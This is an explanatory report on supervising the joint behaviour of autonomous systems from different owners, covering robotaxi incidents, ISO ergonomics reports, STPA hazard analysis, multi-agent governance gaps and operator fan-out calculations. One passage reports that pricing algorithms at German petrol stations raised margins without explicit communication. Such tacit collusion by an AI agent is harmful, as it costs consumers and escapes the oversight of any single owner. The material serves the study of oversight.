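# Human roles for supervising the joint behaviour of interacting autonomous systems

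## What the problem is and where the idea of a new role came from

People who supervise autonomous systems watch machines or software that act by themselves, and advise, redirect or stop them when something goes wrong. Each organisation's staff usually supervise its own robots, vehicles or software agents. But systems from different organisations share streets, buildings and computer networks, and together they can behave in ways that none of their makers designed. Usually nobody is in charge of that joint behaviour. Researchers in ergonomics, the study of how to fit work and equipment to people, have not settled whether somebody should be, or what knowledge and powers the job would require.

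A small collision in Los Angeles illustrates the usual arrangement. On the night of 27 December 2024, a Serve Robotics delivery robot was crossing a street in West Hollywood. It reached the kerb, backed up a little to correct its line and started toward the ramp, and a driverless Waymo taxi turning right hit it. TechCrunch's *A Waymo robotaxi and a Serve delivery robot collided in Los Angeles* (2024) gives both companies' accounts. Waymo's spokesperson said that the car's software had correctly classified the robot as an inanimate object and had braked hard before hitting it at 4 miles per hour. Neither machine was damaged, and both drove off after standing locked together for a minute. Serve's spokesperson confirmed that a remote supervisor was controlling the robot at the time, which was still Serve's practice at intersections.

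Serve's supervisor thus had charge of only the robot, and it is less clear who had charge of the car. After a collision, a Waymo car notifies the company's Fleet Response team, which reviews the scene remotely, but TechCrunch could not establish whether the team received an alert on this occasion, or whether either machine needed human help to get free. *Advice, not control* is a later description of Waymo's remote assistance, in which a person at a distance advises a vehicle that keeps control of its own movement. Waymo's remote assistants do not continuously monitor a vehicle or a set of vehicles. They answer specific requests from the car's software, which may use or reject their advice. A car whose software has registered no difficulty sends no request, so under that arrangement a Waymo employee would have had little reason to look at the Serve robot before the collision. TechCrunch mentions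 no contact between the two companies' staff during the event, only afterwards, about avoiding a repeat.

Similar encounters have happened since. In October 2026 pedestrians in Austin, Texas, filmed a Waymo, a Tesla Cybercab and a car from Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, blocking one another. Herger (2026), in *First Robotaxi Triell*, called it the first three-way standoff on film, after earlier ones between two cars. About a week later Alvarez (2026), in *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin*, reported that a Waymo had turned right into the wrong lane and stopped nose to nose with a Cybercab while a second Waymo came up behind the Cybercab. The evidence for both incidents is thin, consisting of a bystander's video in October and a passenger's photographs and posts in November. It shows that different owners' vehicles do obstruct one another, but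 not what any remote employee saw or did.

### Terms

An *RIA system* is a robotic, intelligent or autonomous system, such as a delivery robot or a software agent. The term comes from a technical report by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). An *owner* is the organisation that operates a system and answers for it, whether or not it built the system. A *supervisor* is a person who watches systems that act by themselves and may advise, redirect or stop them. Serve's employee at the intersection clearly fits this description. Waymo's remote assistants are a borderline case because they look only when the car's software sends a request.

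*Emergent behaviour* is behaviour of a group of interacting systems that nobody could find by examining each system alone. Boy, Disdier, Jankovic and Masson, in a paper from INCOSE's *HSI 2024* conference, wrote that complex sociotechnical systems (people and technology working together) are likely to show emergent properties that are hard to anticipate at design time. They gave a system's sensitivity to its operational context as one cause. For a robotaxi, that context now includes other companies' robotaxis.

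Of the two Austin incidents, only the one in October was emergent behaviour under this definition. Three cars, each running its own software, reached a deadlock that none of them could have produced on an empty street. The November jam involved two owners, but its cause was an ordinary fault, a wrong turn that an engineer could in principle find by studying the one car that made it. The Los Angeles collision is harder to classify. According to Waymo, its car behaved as its designers intended. The person who posted the video said that the Serve robot had run a red light, and the footage does not settle the point. An investigator would probably need both companies' records to decide whether one machine had failed or whether both had worked as intended and the collision came from their interaction.

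There is no settled job title for a person responsible for the joint behaviour of systems that belong to different owners. *Cross-owner supervisor* is a working term for that person. It does not assume that only one person does the job, or that whoever does it can take control of any of the systems.

### Three sources of mismatch

Systems that work well at home can still fit badly together, and the misfit can come from culture, from organisation or from law.

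Cultural mismatch is a difference in the manners each party expects. Human drivers who meet on a narrow street settle who goes first by eye contact, a gesture or local habit. According to a Chinese news report, 快科技's *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026), the person who filmed the October standoff described the Waymo as creeping forward without giving way, while the Cybercab reversed to make room, moved up again, and still could not clear the road. Creeping forward and backing off are both reasonable if the other party can interpret them. All three companies are American, so this kind of mismatch can occur within one country, but crossing borders can add to it because habits of yielding, queueing and keeping one's distance differ from place to place.

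Organisational mismatch concerns goals, data and the chain of command. Serve assigned a person to control its robot through the intersection. Waymo's car is designed to drive itself, and its software initiates any request for human advice. Each practice makes sense for the company that chose it. But when the machines met, the robot had a human in command, while the car may have had no human attending to it. Neither company had any evident means of instructing the other's staff or seeing the other's data.

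Legal mismatch concerns who may intervene and who is liable. When a Waymo blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin in early 2026, a local police officer got in and moved the car, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026). A remote supervisor from a rival robotaxi company, watching through that company's own cameras, would have lacked the officer's public authority over the road and physical access to the car. Liability is also unclear. TechCrunch asked Waymo and Serve how they would divide responsibility if a future collision caused real damage, and got no concrete answer.

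These mismatches call for different remedies. When vehicles from different fleets yield poorly to each other on a street, someone who knows how each fleet tends to yield can deal with the problem, provided that the owners share that knowledge. Separate chains of command need a line of communication and some agreement on whose instructions count. Only a law or contract can settle doubt about the right to intervene, however skilled the supervisor is. The reach of any remedy also depends on whether the systems are under one organisation, several organisations with shared rules, or no common authority.

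The remedy may not have to be a person. 快科技 attributed the October deadlock to the lack of any way for different companies' software to negotiate right of way. If this is right, a common protocol between vehicles could clear the narrow street without a supervisor, and probably faster than a human could. The case for a human role then rests on situations that the protocol's designers did not foresee, or in which somebody has to make decisions about another owner's property or answer for the result. Even in those situations, a human who sees only one company's half of the scene has little advantage over the software. The case for a cross-owner supervisor is therefore weaker if owners refuse to share information.

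### The ISO technical report of 2020

Ergonomists listed the management of emergent behaviour as an unresolved issue in Part 810 of ISO's *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2020), also known as ISO/TR 9241-810. The European standards body adopted the text unchanged as CEN's *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2022). The ISO document is a technical report, so it provides information but sets no requirements. Its working group described the focus as "breadth not depth, and issues not answers" and left solutions to future standards.

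The group started from current applications of the technology and reasoned forward to systems that would be more connected, more complex, less predictable and more social. Its members considered the concerns of users and other interested parties in several industries about future jobs, organisational structures, safety, trust, rights and culture. They drew on published sources (including the literature of futurology), regulatory work, remarks by people they called "astute observers", and reports of existing and planned products. The project team then debated the results at length. This is a reasonable way to find out what might go wrong, but it relies on informed expert judgement and does not measure how often the problems occur or test any remedy.

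The group also declined to list formal definitions. Its members found that existing standards define robotic, intelligent and autonomous technologies differently for different purposes, and they preferred common words that most readers would understand. They also said that the three adjectives in "RIA" are not conceptually independent and together describe types of intelligent agent, such as an autonomous car, an intelligent building or a care robot.

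The working group mainly argued that ergonomics had to move beyond the idea of tool use. Earlier standards in the same series dealt with interactive tools and the physical surroundings in which people use them. A tool has an identifiable user, who can put it down when it malfunctions. The group expected people's dealings with RIA systems to be closer to a relationship, with people and agents forming teams around a shared goal. To explain the difference, it asked readers to think about how they would tell that cooperation with another person had broken down, interpret a colleague's odd behaviour, predict people who are active in the same place without coordinating with anyone, and find a safe state to fall back on. Readers were then to imagine an RIA system in the other person's place. Serve's supervisor faced much the same problem of predicting uncoordinated activity on the night of the collision.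 The group concluded that ergonomists would have to move into areas of psychology and sociology that few of them deal with regularly.

The working group sorted the human issues of RIA systems into six categories, one of which is interaction between several systems. The document's scope gives the example of "conflicting behaviours between the RIA systems under the same circumstances". Jonathan Earthy's slides on robotics and maritime automation, *Evolution of Human Factors standards*, match each category with the safety requirements it calls for and the place where those requirements would belong. Earthy chairs the ISO subcommittee that prepared the technical report.

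| Category of issue | What safety requirements would cover | Where they would sit |
|---|---|---|
| Effects of a system on people | Effects on individuals that designers must prevent | Regulation, within rights and occupational health and safety |
| Interaction between a person and a system | Situations to prevent, acceptable delay, authority to decide or override | A performance standard, possibly mandatory |
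| Several systems interacting, with effects on people | Degree of transparency, ability to override | Regulation, business practices, engineering standards, contract |
| Systems and organisations | Processes, governance, effects on stakeholders, learning behaviour | Sector codes and standards of practice, possibly mandatory |
| Social, cultural and ethical | Fairness, trust, offence, safeguarding, privacy | Regulation or convention, possibly a religious ruling, probably tort law |
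| Emergent societal | Loss of control, accountability | International conventions and regulations |

For interacting systems, Earthy listed transparency and the ability to override. Applied to the Los Angeles collision, transparency could mean that Serve's supervisor knew the Waymo was about to turn, or that Waymo's software had information that a person was steering the robot. The ability to override could mean that one of the two companies, or a third party, could have stopped both machines. Earthy did not specify in the slides who would have that ability. In the row for one person and one system, Earthy wrote instead of *authority* to decide or override. The slides are terse, so the difference may be accidental, but it matters for a role that covers machines with different owners, because being able to stop another company's vehicle does not give someone the right to do so.

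The places Earthy named for such requirements also differ in reach. A contract binds the companies that sign it, which suits a port or a warehouse, where the operator can make every robot's owner sign before entry. No operator controls entry to a public street in this way, and a company that begins service there tomorrow has no contract with those already there. Regulation can cover all of them within one territory. Engineering standards can apply across borders, but usually only when a law or a customer demands compliance. A cross-owner supervisor would also need governance, which the table lists under organisations, and accountability, which it lists under emergent societal issues. Anyone writing a job description would have to combine these from categories that the working group kept separate.

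In the same slides, Earthy listed models for the relationship between people and RIA systems. They include augmenting a person's abilities, replacing a person, controlling from a distance, teaming, and governance by the machines themselves. Earthy noted that the list lacked models for organisational, cultural and societal relationships with RIA systems. A role supervising the joint behaviour of several organisations' machines would belong in this missing category. Earthy also listed as unresolved how to define a system and its boundaries, and who the user is. The question of the user matters here because joint behaviour can affect people who use none of the systems, such as a pedestrian who has to walk around three deadlocked robotaxis.

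The phrase closest to the idea of a new role is "Management of emergent behaviour", which ISO's contents list gives as the title of a clause in Annex D, on changes that ergonomics standards require. The clause comes under social, cultural and ethical issues, next to clauses on cultural ergonomics, the work system and the dynamic division of functions between humans and machines. The annex has a separate part on multiple systems interacting, which has no subdivisions. ISO sells the full text, and only the contents list, a sample and the authors' own papers are freely available. The title shows that the working group counted emergent behaviour among the things that ergonomics standards should help people manage, but it does not identify who would manage it.

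### The successor project

ISO still lists the 2020 edition as current but is preparing a successor. The draft is Part 812 of ISO's *Ergonomics of human-system interaction*, subtitled "Guidance on Artificial Intelligence Systems". ISO began the project in the same subcommittee on 20 February 2024, and the comment period on the committee draft closed on 31 August 2025. A separate committee has drafted general guidance on human oversight of AI, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2025).

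Part 812 is to be a full International Standard with practical guidelines for ergonomists and interface designers. Its scope repeats five of the six items in the scope of the 2020 document, including the effect on users when several RIA systems interact and behave in conflicting ways. It omits the sixth, which covered the "complex system-of-systems and sociotechnical impacts" of RIA systems, particularly on society and government. Engineers use "system of systems" for a set of independently run systems that together produce some larger result, so the omitted item was the closest to the cross-owner case. The remaining items are more about the person affected by a conflict between machines than the person who might manage it.

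Part 812 is intended to build on best practice in supervisory command and control and on the field's lessons from working with intelligent assistants. Command and control is a mature practice, and much of it should help someone supervising many machines at once. But it normally assumes that the supervisor has authority over the units on the screen. Serve's supervisor had authority over the delivery robot but not the Waymo.

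## Theory: how sound systems go wrong together, and what a supervisor would need

Two machines can each work exactly as their makers intended and still obstruct each other. For a supervisor who can command only one of them, better engineering of either machine may not remove this problem. A constructed example with two delivery robots is simple enough to work out in full.

### Two robots in a corridor

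A hospital corridor runs north to south and has room for two robots side by side. One robot drives north along the middle and another drives south toward it. Each has a fixed rule to move to one side for oncoming traffic and carry on. The northbound robot's maker built it for right-hand traffic, so it moves to its right, which is east. The southbound robot's maker built it for left-hand traffic, so it moves to its left, which is also east because it faces the other way. The robots now block each other on the east side while the west side is empty.

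| Northbound robot | Southbound robot | Sides they take | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps right | Keeps right | East and west | They pass |
| Keeps left | Keeps left | West and east | They pass |
| Keeps right | Keeps left | Both east | They block each other |
| Keeps left | Keeps right | Both west | They block each other |

Two robots of the same make always get past each other, so a maker that tests only its own robots together will find nothing wrong, however long the test runs. Neither make's rule is faulty, and the trouble arises only when robots of different makes meet, which makes it emergent behaviour in the strict sense.

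Suppose both makers have added a second rule that tells a robot to move to the other side if something is still in the way. This works well for a parked trolley. In the corridor, each robot's sensors show an object ahead and free space to the west, so both robots move west and meet again. Then both move east. If they keep moving at the same moment, this continues until a battery runs out or somebody steps in. If one robot reacts noticeably faster, it leaves the east side before the slower one starts to move, so the slower one can drive on. A real pair with slightly varying reaction times might therefore block each other for a few rounds one day and not at all the next, which would make the fault hard to reproduce.

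The robots can clear the block by choosing at random. Whenever a robot meets a block, it switches sides with probability one half and otherwise stays where it is. This gives four equally likely outcomes. The block remains if both robots stay or both switch, and clears if only one switches, so each round clears it with probability one half. The average number of rounds, E, satisfies E = 1 + E/2, because one round always takes place and half the time the robots are back where they started. So E = 2. The probability that the robots are still stuck after n rounds is (1/2)ⁿ, which is about 3 per cent after five rounds and about one in a thousand after ten.

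One maker can carry out this repair alone. If the robots switch independently with probabilities p and q, a round clears the block with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). When both always switch, this probability is zero and the robots loop forever. When p is one half, it is one half whatever q is, so a maker who builds in the coin toss doesn't need to know how the other make behaves. If one robot always stays while the other switches, the block clears in a single round, but the makers have to agree on which robot stays, because two robots that both stay will never pass.

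Goodrich, Adams and Scheutz formally define this kind of obstruction in *Autonomy Reconsidered*. A robot's *success potential* is the set of courses of events in which its algorithm reaches the goal within a time limit. Its *fulfilment* is the size of that set divided by the size of the set of everything the robot might do in that time. *Interference* is the set of courses of events that a group loses when newcomers join it, such as when one robot blocks the path to another's goal. Each robot has a fulfilment of one in an empty corridor, but together they have a fulfilment of zero under the rule of always switching. With the coin toss and time for n rounds, their fulfilment is 1 − (1/2)ⁿ if size is measured by probability.

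The same paper includes 1,800 simulated trials in which swarms of 50, 100 or 200 identical robots searched for a goal and passed its location to their neighbours. In open space, a larger share of the robots reached the goal as the swarm grew. Among obstacles the effect reversed. At the higher of two obstacle densities, an average of 20 per cent of the robots reached the goal in swarms of 50, but only a few per cent in swarms of 200, because the obstacles broke up the network the robots used to share information. Goodrich and colleagues set the number of obstacles as a percentage of the number of robots, so larger swarms also faced more obstacles, and the trials do not isolate the effect of the extra robots. They do show that a successful test in an open hall is weak evidence of how a swarm will perform in a cluttered building, even when all the robots are the same.

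### Hazard analysis with several controllers

Engineers have traditionally checked a complicated machine by dividing it into parts, estimating how often each part fails, and combining the estimates. According to *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), this approach assumes that the parts work independently, behave the same alone as in the whole, and have no feedback loops, and that analysts can examine interactions two at a time. The corridor example violates the assumption about feedback, because each robot's move changes the scene the other responds to. It satisfies the assumption about pairs, since a test with one robot of each make would expose the problem. But ten makes form 45 mixed pairs, and tests of two vehicles might not reveal a three-vehicle jam like the one in Austin in October 2026.

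One of the handbook's cases involves systems with different owners. A car rental company in Washington State had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. Drivers parked these cars on ferries and switched off the engines, so the devices disabled the cars when the ferries moved. The ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived to tow the cars off. Every component had worked, and no one could have foreseen the jam unless the rental company's engineers had thought about ferries or the ferry operator had thought about anti-theft devices.

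Nancy Leveson's accident model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), covers such cases because it treats safety as a problem of control and not only of preventing failures. In this model, accidents happen when nothing enforces the limits a system has to stay within. STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is a hazard analysis method based on STAMP. Its users first identify the losses they want to prevent and the system states that could lead to them. They then draw the system as a set of control loops, look for commands that could lead to a loss, and work out why a controller might give such a command or why a safe command might not take effect.

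*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) describes the elements of a control loop. A controller, which may be software or a person, sends *control actions* to the process it controls and receives feedback. It uses the feedback and other information to form a *process model*, a picture of the current situation. A control algorithm then uses this model to select the next action. Psychologists call a human controller's process model a mental model.

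In the corridor, the losses might be late medicine and an obstructed escape route. The hazard is that two robots face each other on the same side for longer than, say, thirty seconds. Inverting the hazard gives the constraint that robots must take opposite sides when they meet. The handbook also recommends a constraint for when the hazard occurs anyway. Here, it would be that something must detect and clear the block.

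By convention, a higher position in the control structure diagram means more authority. Each robot's software sits above its motors, and each owner's supervisor sits above the software. These form two columns, and the main weakness is that nothing sits above both and no line of communication connects them.

The command "move to the west side" is safe if the other robot stays and unsafe if the other robot also moves west, so nobody can tell whether it is safe by examining only one robot. The cause is the robot's process model, which correctly shows an object to the east and free space to the west when the software selects the move, but is out of date a second later. The model also omits the other robot's rule. A set of slides hosted by IPA, Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency, lists inconsistent process models, delayed feedback and missing communication with another controller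 among the possible causes of unsafe control, and all three are present here.

The slides also list conflicting control actions, which can take two forms. In the corridor, each controller commands its own machine, and the conflict is over the space between them. In other cases, two controllers command the same machine, and Leveson and Thomas warn of designs in which neither can detect or resolve the contradiction. A hospital could create this second kind of conflict by appointing a cross-owner supervisor, who might tell the northbound robot to wait while its owner's supervisor tells it to go. Any such role must therefore come with a rule for whose order takes precedence.

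Giving each robot its own human supervisor does not necessarily help either. Two sensible supervisors, each watching only their own robot's camera, might both order their robots to wait and then both order them to change sides. They would be stuck in the same way as the robots, although they could resolve it with a telephone call. A supervisor acting alone could also clear the corridor if the southbound robot is still switching sides every round, by ordering the northbound robot to stay put. Authority over both robots is useful, but a supervisor here can manage without it by knowing what the other robot will do and being fairly sure that nobody else is about to intervene.

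The handbook's example of a controller above everyone is air traffic control. If every airline chose its own times and routes, too many aircraft might try to land in Chicago or at Heathrow at 5 pm. Controllers manage the separation of aircraft and the total flow of traffic, which no single airline can secure, sometimes to the disadvantage of an individual flight. Leveson and Thomas also count design, procedures, insurance and law as forms of control. For example, a hospital rule that every robot must keep to the right would enforce the corridor's constraint without a supervisor.

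STPA has a practical difficulty when the machines belong to different companies. Its handbook advises analysts to draw the system boundary around the parts that the system's designers can influence, which leaves the other company's robot outside. Analysts can still account for that robot, because STPA defines hazards against worst-case surroundings, which could include a robot with the opposite passing rule, but only if somebody thinks of such a robot. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Controlling interactions with other systems*, guidance from the University of York, makes it an explicit duty to identify and manage unsafe interactions with other robots and with manually controlled machines, even when a robot seems safe in itself.

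Leveson and Thomas report that in comparisons STPA found every accident scenario that older methods found, and many more. This is the developers' own summary, and it does not show how well STPA works when a competitor withholds half the design.

### Three governance settings and two gaps

What the owners have agreed determines who can obtain the missing half of the design and who can change it. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) sort deployments by the minimum set of shared rules that binds any two interacting agents. They wrote the report at the Gradient Institute, a research organisation, for the Australian government's industry department. It covers software agents built on large language models, and they do not claim that the framework extends to other kinds of machine. But the distinctions are about organisations, so they carry over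 to robots fairly easily.

Under *singular governance*, one organisation deploys every agent and can impose rules on all of them. A hospital that owns both makes of robot could reprogram one, or have the supplier do it. Under *federated governance*, several organisations deploy agents under a common framework, which they may negotiate among themselves or accept from a platform or site operator. The framework includes an agreement that binds the participants and an infrastructure of shared message formats, identities and records. An office building that admits only robots whose owners sign its traffic rules would be an example. In an *open environment*, there is no central authority, and shared standards apply only to those who choose to adopt them. A public pavement has traffic law, which the software agents in the report may lack, but there might still be no common rule for how two companies'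 robots pass each other.

An owner can be mistaken about which setting applies. Reid and colleagues describe a company that builds a service agent for human customers and treats it as an internal system. If a customer sends a software agent instead, the system now includes an agent the company does not govern. A hospital with its own fleet is in the same position when a supplier's robot enters the building. The boundary can also fall inside one organisation, because the report counts a division or team with its own authority as a separate unit. If the pharmacy and the kitchen each buy robots, the hospital may have a federation without having written the agreement.

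Two gaps appear once several organisations are involved. The first, the *population-scale monitoring gap*, exists when an owner can see everything its own agents do but not the wider pattern they contribute to. In the corridor example, suppose that 5 per cent of the robots in a district, all from one owner, keep left, that the rest keep right, and that they meet at random. Then 9.5 per cent of all meetings (2 × 0.05 × 0.95) begin with a block. The left-keeping fleet's supervisor will see blocks in about 95 per cent of that fleet's meetings and may conclude that the fleet is defective. A supervisor of right-keeping robots will see blocks in about 5 per cent of their meetings and may attribute them to chance. Only someone with both sets of records can see that blocks occur in every meeting between a left-keeping and a right-keeping robot, and in no others.

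Reid and colleagues give an example from an actual market, citing work by Assad and others on German petrol stations. In markets with two or three sellers, margins rose by roughly 36 per cent after the sellers adopted pricing algorithms. The algorithms had no explicit way to communicate with each other. Anyone reviewing one station's log would probably have found a program responding sensibly to competitors, and the harm was visible only in the market as a whole.

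The *joint evaluation gap* concerns testing before and during deployment. No single participant can evaluate the combined system, because it cannot inspect the other organisations' agents, put them into its own test environment or imitate them accurately. Closing either gap takes cooperation, through shared monitoring or joint tests. Reid and colleagues suggest that an owner who lacks joint tests can simulate plausible counterparts, possibly using copies of its own agent, but they rate this as less valid than joint testing. In the corridor example, copies would fail to reveal the problem, because two copies of the same robot always pass each other. A better set of stand-ins would include robots that keep to the wrong side, wait indefinitely or always switch.

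Both gaps are harder to close in an open environment. In a federation, a platform or site operator stands between the participants and can collect their data. An open environment has no such operator by default, so no organisation is positioned to watch all the participants or responsible for doing so. Reid and colleagues say that methods for monitoring with partial data are at an early stage. They also point out that no single operator can halt a failure that spreads across several platforms, and that it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it ordered a general halt.

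### What an effective supervisor needs

Earthy's slides for the ISO working group called for transparency and the ability to override when several systems interact. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from similar needs but add two conditions that concern the person. Their group combines psychology, law, philosophy and computer science, and takes the purpose of oversight to be the reduction of risk. A person is effective in this role if and only if that person has all four of the following:

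- *Causal power*: the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Someone who can only watch does not have it, nor does someone with a "pseudo-option" such as a stop button that does not work.
- *Epistemic access*: sufficient knowledge of the situation, including the risk, the available actions and their likely results. The knowledge may have to cover social and cultural matters, but it need not be perfect.
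- *Self-control*: the ability to decide on any available course of action and carry it out. Exhaustion can remove it, and so can boredom. Sterz and colleagues give the example of watching a fleet of autonomous vehicles in which so little happens that a normal person's mind wanders.
- *Fitting intentions*: the will to reduce risk while giving due weight to other people's interests. A manager who must both hire the best candidates and check the hiring software for unfairness may have duties that pull in different directions.

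The four conditions come from conceptual argument, supported by psychological research on individual factors, and nobody has tested them together. They are also matters of degree. How much knowledge or power is "sufficient" depends on the case, and Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave the threshold open. Their examples concern one person overseeing one system, but the table extends the conditions to a supervisor of the corridor in each of the Gradient Institute's settings.

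| Condition | Singular: one hospital owns both makes | Federated: two owners accept one building's rules | Open: two owners meet on a public pavement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Present. The supervisor can order either robot to wait. | Depends on the agreement. Without a clause on commands, each supervisor controls one robot. | Partial. A supervisor can hold one robot and hope that the other moves. |
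| Epistemic access | Obtainable. The hospital can read both logs and learn both passing rules, though someone has to piece the records together. | Depends on shared records and on whether owners disclose their passing rules. | Poor. The camera shows the other robot but not its rule, its owner's plans or whether anyone is watching it. |
| Self-control | Depends on workload and job design. | The same, with added time pressure if an order needs another owner's consent. | The same, with added time pressure if the supervisor must first find out whom to call. |
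| Fitting intentions | Likely, since the hospital bears the cost whichever robot is late. Rival departments could weaken this. | Doubtful if one owner employs the supervisor, better if the building does. | Doubtful. Each owner pays for the progress of its own robot and nobody pays for the joint result. |

Causal power and epistemic access both weaken as the systems share fewer rules, and each is of little use without the other. A building manager who can see both robots on a screen but cannot command them is a mere observer under the definition. Someone who can stop every robot in the building but doesn't know what each is carrying could halt an urgent delivery to clear a harmless jam. Self-control varies much less with ownership. It depends mainly on how heavy and monotonous the work is, and human limits on both have been measured.

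A supervisor's intentions may be the condition that job descriptions most easily overlook. In the wide corridor, giving way takes a few seconds, so a supervisor has little reason to refuse. In a corridor with room for only one robot, one has to reverse, and two supervisors who answer for their own deliveries would each prefer that the other's robot do it. Goodrich and colleagues formally describe a related trade-off, in which a person who helps a robot extends what it can achieve but has less attention left for other tasks. An owner whose employee spends the morning freeing a competitor's robots loses that employee's attention and gains only part of the benefit. The problem is worse in pricing, because the sellers profit from the joint behaviour and their supervisors have no commercial reason to stop it.

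The four conditions also affect who can be blamed. Sterz and colleagues argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible for an outcome. By that standard, a supervisor on the pavement who can neither learn the other robot's rule nor command it is responsible for how they handle one robot, but hardly for the jam. An employer or regulator who wants someone to answer for the joint result would first have to give that person the missing information and powers. Sterz and colleagues limit their argument to moral responsibility. They warn against treating it as a template for law, where definitions differ between fields and countries.

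### Whether anyone can supervise what nobody predicted

All this assumes that a supervisor has some idea of what to look for. Judge and Elahi, in *Regulation fit-for-complexity*, doubt that this is possible in the usual sense. They wrote their review for Engineering X, a programme founded by the Royal Academy of Engineering and Lloyd's Register Foundation. They argue that ordinary reasoning from cause to effect fails for emergent behaviour in highly connected systems. They think people can navigate such systems but not control them, and that the illusion of control is itself dangerous.

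Their best example is the British power cut of August 2019. After a lightning strike, the transmission network responded as intended, disconnecting more than a million customers for about 45 minutes. Most other services recovered quickly, but the disturbance tripped the control systems of 60 commuter trains, and half of them needed a technician on board to restart. This led to 23 train evacuations, 371 cancellations and the closure of major London stations for several hours on a Friday evening. A supervisor who watched only the electricity network would have seen the response succeed while the worst public disruption was still developing on the railways.

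Leveson and Thomas take the opposite position, that emergent properties are controllable if someone constrains both the parts and their interactions. Air traffic controllers, for example, keep aircraft a minimum distance apart, which protects against many conflicts that nobody has foreseen. Reid and colleagues are also fairly optimistic. They write that multi-agent risks "rarely happen without warning" because they grow out of conditions that people can identify in advance, such as agents that share the same underlying model, free-text messages between agents, and a pace of work that human reviewers cannot match. However, their claim covers only systems under a single owner, and they do not count how often a warning came first. A supervisor who cannot inspect other owners' agents may not see these conditions.

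The two positions partly address different questions. Judge and Elahi deny that anyone can reliably predict the course of events, while Leveson and Thomas claim that people can keep a chosen property within limits. Both can be right, as the coin-tossing robots show. Nobody can predict whether a particular block will last one round or six, but about ten in every 10,000 blocks should last more than ten rounds. A supervisor could ask for an alert whenever a block lasts that long. If a hundred alerts came for every 10,000 blocks instead of ten, something would have changed, perhaps the arrival of a third make or a software update that removed the coin toss. The supervisor could start investigating before knowing which change had occurred.

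This kind of forecast holds only while the machines keep to their rules. Reid and colleagues stress that agents built on language models adapt to one another and to their surroundings, so a test from six months ago may describe conditions that no longer exist. The alert threshold would then need regular revision, and a supervisor would have less reason to assume that all is well when no alert appears.

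Supervisors can depend less on forecasts if they define a hazard as STPA does, by the dangerous state rather than its cause. They can watch for robots that have stood in a corridor for more than thirty seconds even if they never predicted why the robots would stop. This protects against unforeseen causes of a foreseen hazard, which probably account for much of what goes wrong in corridors and on streets. It would not have helped a rental company that had never listed "cars stuck on a ferry" as a state to avoid. The first sign of trouble in that case was the jam itself, and the ferry operator needed tow trucks.

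## Laboratory and field experiments: people supervising many robots

A supervisor who watches for dangerous states has to divide attention among all the machines on the screen. The usual measure of a supervisor's capacity is *fan-out*, the number of robots one person can supervise before performance falls. Fan-out is easy to calculate, but the calculation depends on an assumption that is likely to be false when robots interact.

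### How many robots one person can serve

Suppose a delivery robot works well alone for two minutes and then needs 30 seconds of a person's help. The two minutes are its *neglect time* (NT), and the 30 seconds are its *interaction time* (IT). While this robot runs unattended, the person has time to help four others for 30 seconds each, and can therefore look after five robots in all. In general,

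fan-out = NT/IT + 1.

*FleetScape* (2026), a study of a mixed-reality table for supervising drones, shows how such numbers are calculated. It timed people in three pilot studies to decide how many drones to use in the main one. Planning a new route for a drone took about 51 seconds, taking manual control after a collision warning or a loss of GPS took about 38, and starting a take-off after charging took about 5. Each drone needed one of these interactions every 263 seconds on average. The study's formula divides this interval by the interaction time, which is equivalent to the formula above if the interval runs from the start of one interaction to the start of the next. Half of the interactions were take-offs, so the average interaction lasted between 22 and 28 seconds. This gives a fan-out of about 9 to 12 drones.

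The formula assumes perfect timing, with each robot asking for help just as the person finishes with the one before. Real requests sometimes coincide. Suppose the two delivery-robot times vary randomly (exponentially, in the language of queueing theory) around the same averages of 120 and 30 seconds. The standard queueing model for one helper then gives these results:

| Robots | Average wait for help | Share of time the person is busy | Robots working at any moment |
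|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 seconds | 38 per cent | 1.5 |
| 3 | 14 seconds | 55 per cent | 2.2 |
| 4 | 24 seconds | 69 per cent | 2.8 |
| 5 | 37 seconds | 80 per cent | 3.2 |
| 8 | 98 seconds | 97 per cent | 3.9 |

With five robots and perfect timing, four would be working at any moment. With random timing only 3.2 are, although the person is idle for a fifth of the time. A cautious correction treats a robot that is waiting (WT) as costing as much as a robot that is getting help:

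fan-out = NT/(IT + WT) + 1.

With three robots, the average wait is 14 seconds and the corrected formula gives a maximum of 3.7 robots. With four, the wait is 24 seconds and the maximum drops to 3.2, so four robots are too many and the fan-out falls from five to three.

The table also shows why adding robots eventually stops being worthwhile. One person can keep at most four of these robots working on average, and eight robots come close to that limit. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that Olsen and Wood found a similar levelling-off with real users, who assigned goals to simulated robots in a search task. The benefit of extra robots shrank after about eight. Olsen and Wood suspected that this number depends heavily on the task, and in the 2014 experiments some tasks showed no levelling-off.

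In *Non-Prehensile Manipulation in Clutter with Human-In-The-Loop* (2019), one person gave occasional guidance to robots that were planning how to push objects through clutter. The researchers compared 40 runs with a single robot to 10 runs with four robots in parallel. Running four robots at a time cut the operator's worst-case time for 20 scenes from 100 minutes to 25, but planning took slightly longer and succeeded less often, and the system waited an average of 15 seconds for human input.

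All these calculations assume that robots need help independently of one another. In the corridor with two makes of delivery robot, a block always stops two robots at once. If a single obstruction stops all five robots in the example, the last one waits two minutes and the average wait is 60 seconds, compared with 37 for independent requests. Interaction can occasionally help the supervisor, since one well-chosen order may free both robots in a corridor. But a staffing plan based on averages will miss simultaneous requests, which matter for robotaxi fleets as well. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) timed one person helping one robot to learn manual tasks, and estimated that ten such robots would occupy between 8.5 and 30.8 per cent of an operator's time, depending on the task. The paper warns that these averages do not bound the number of simultaneous alerts or the waiting times.

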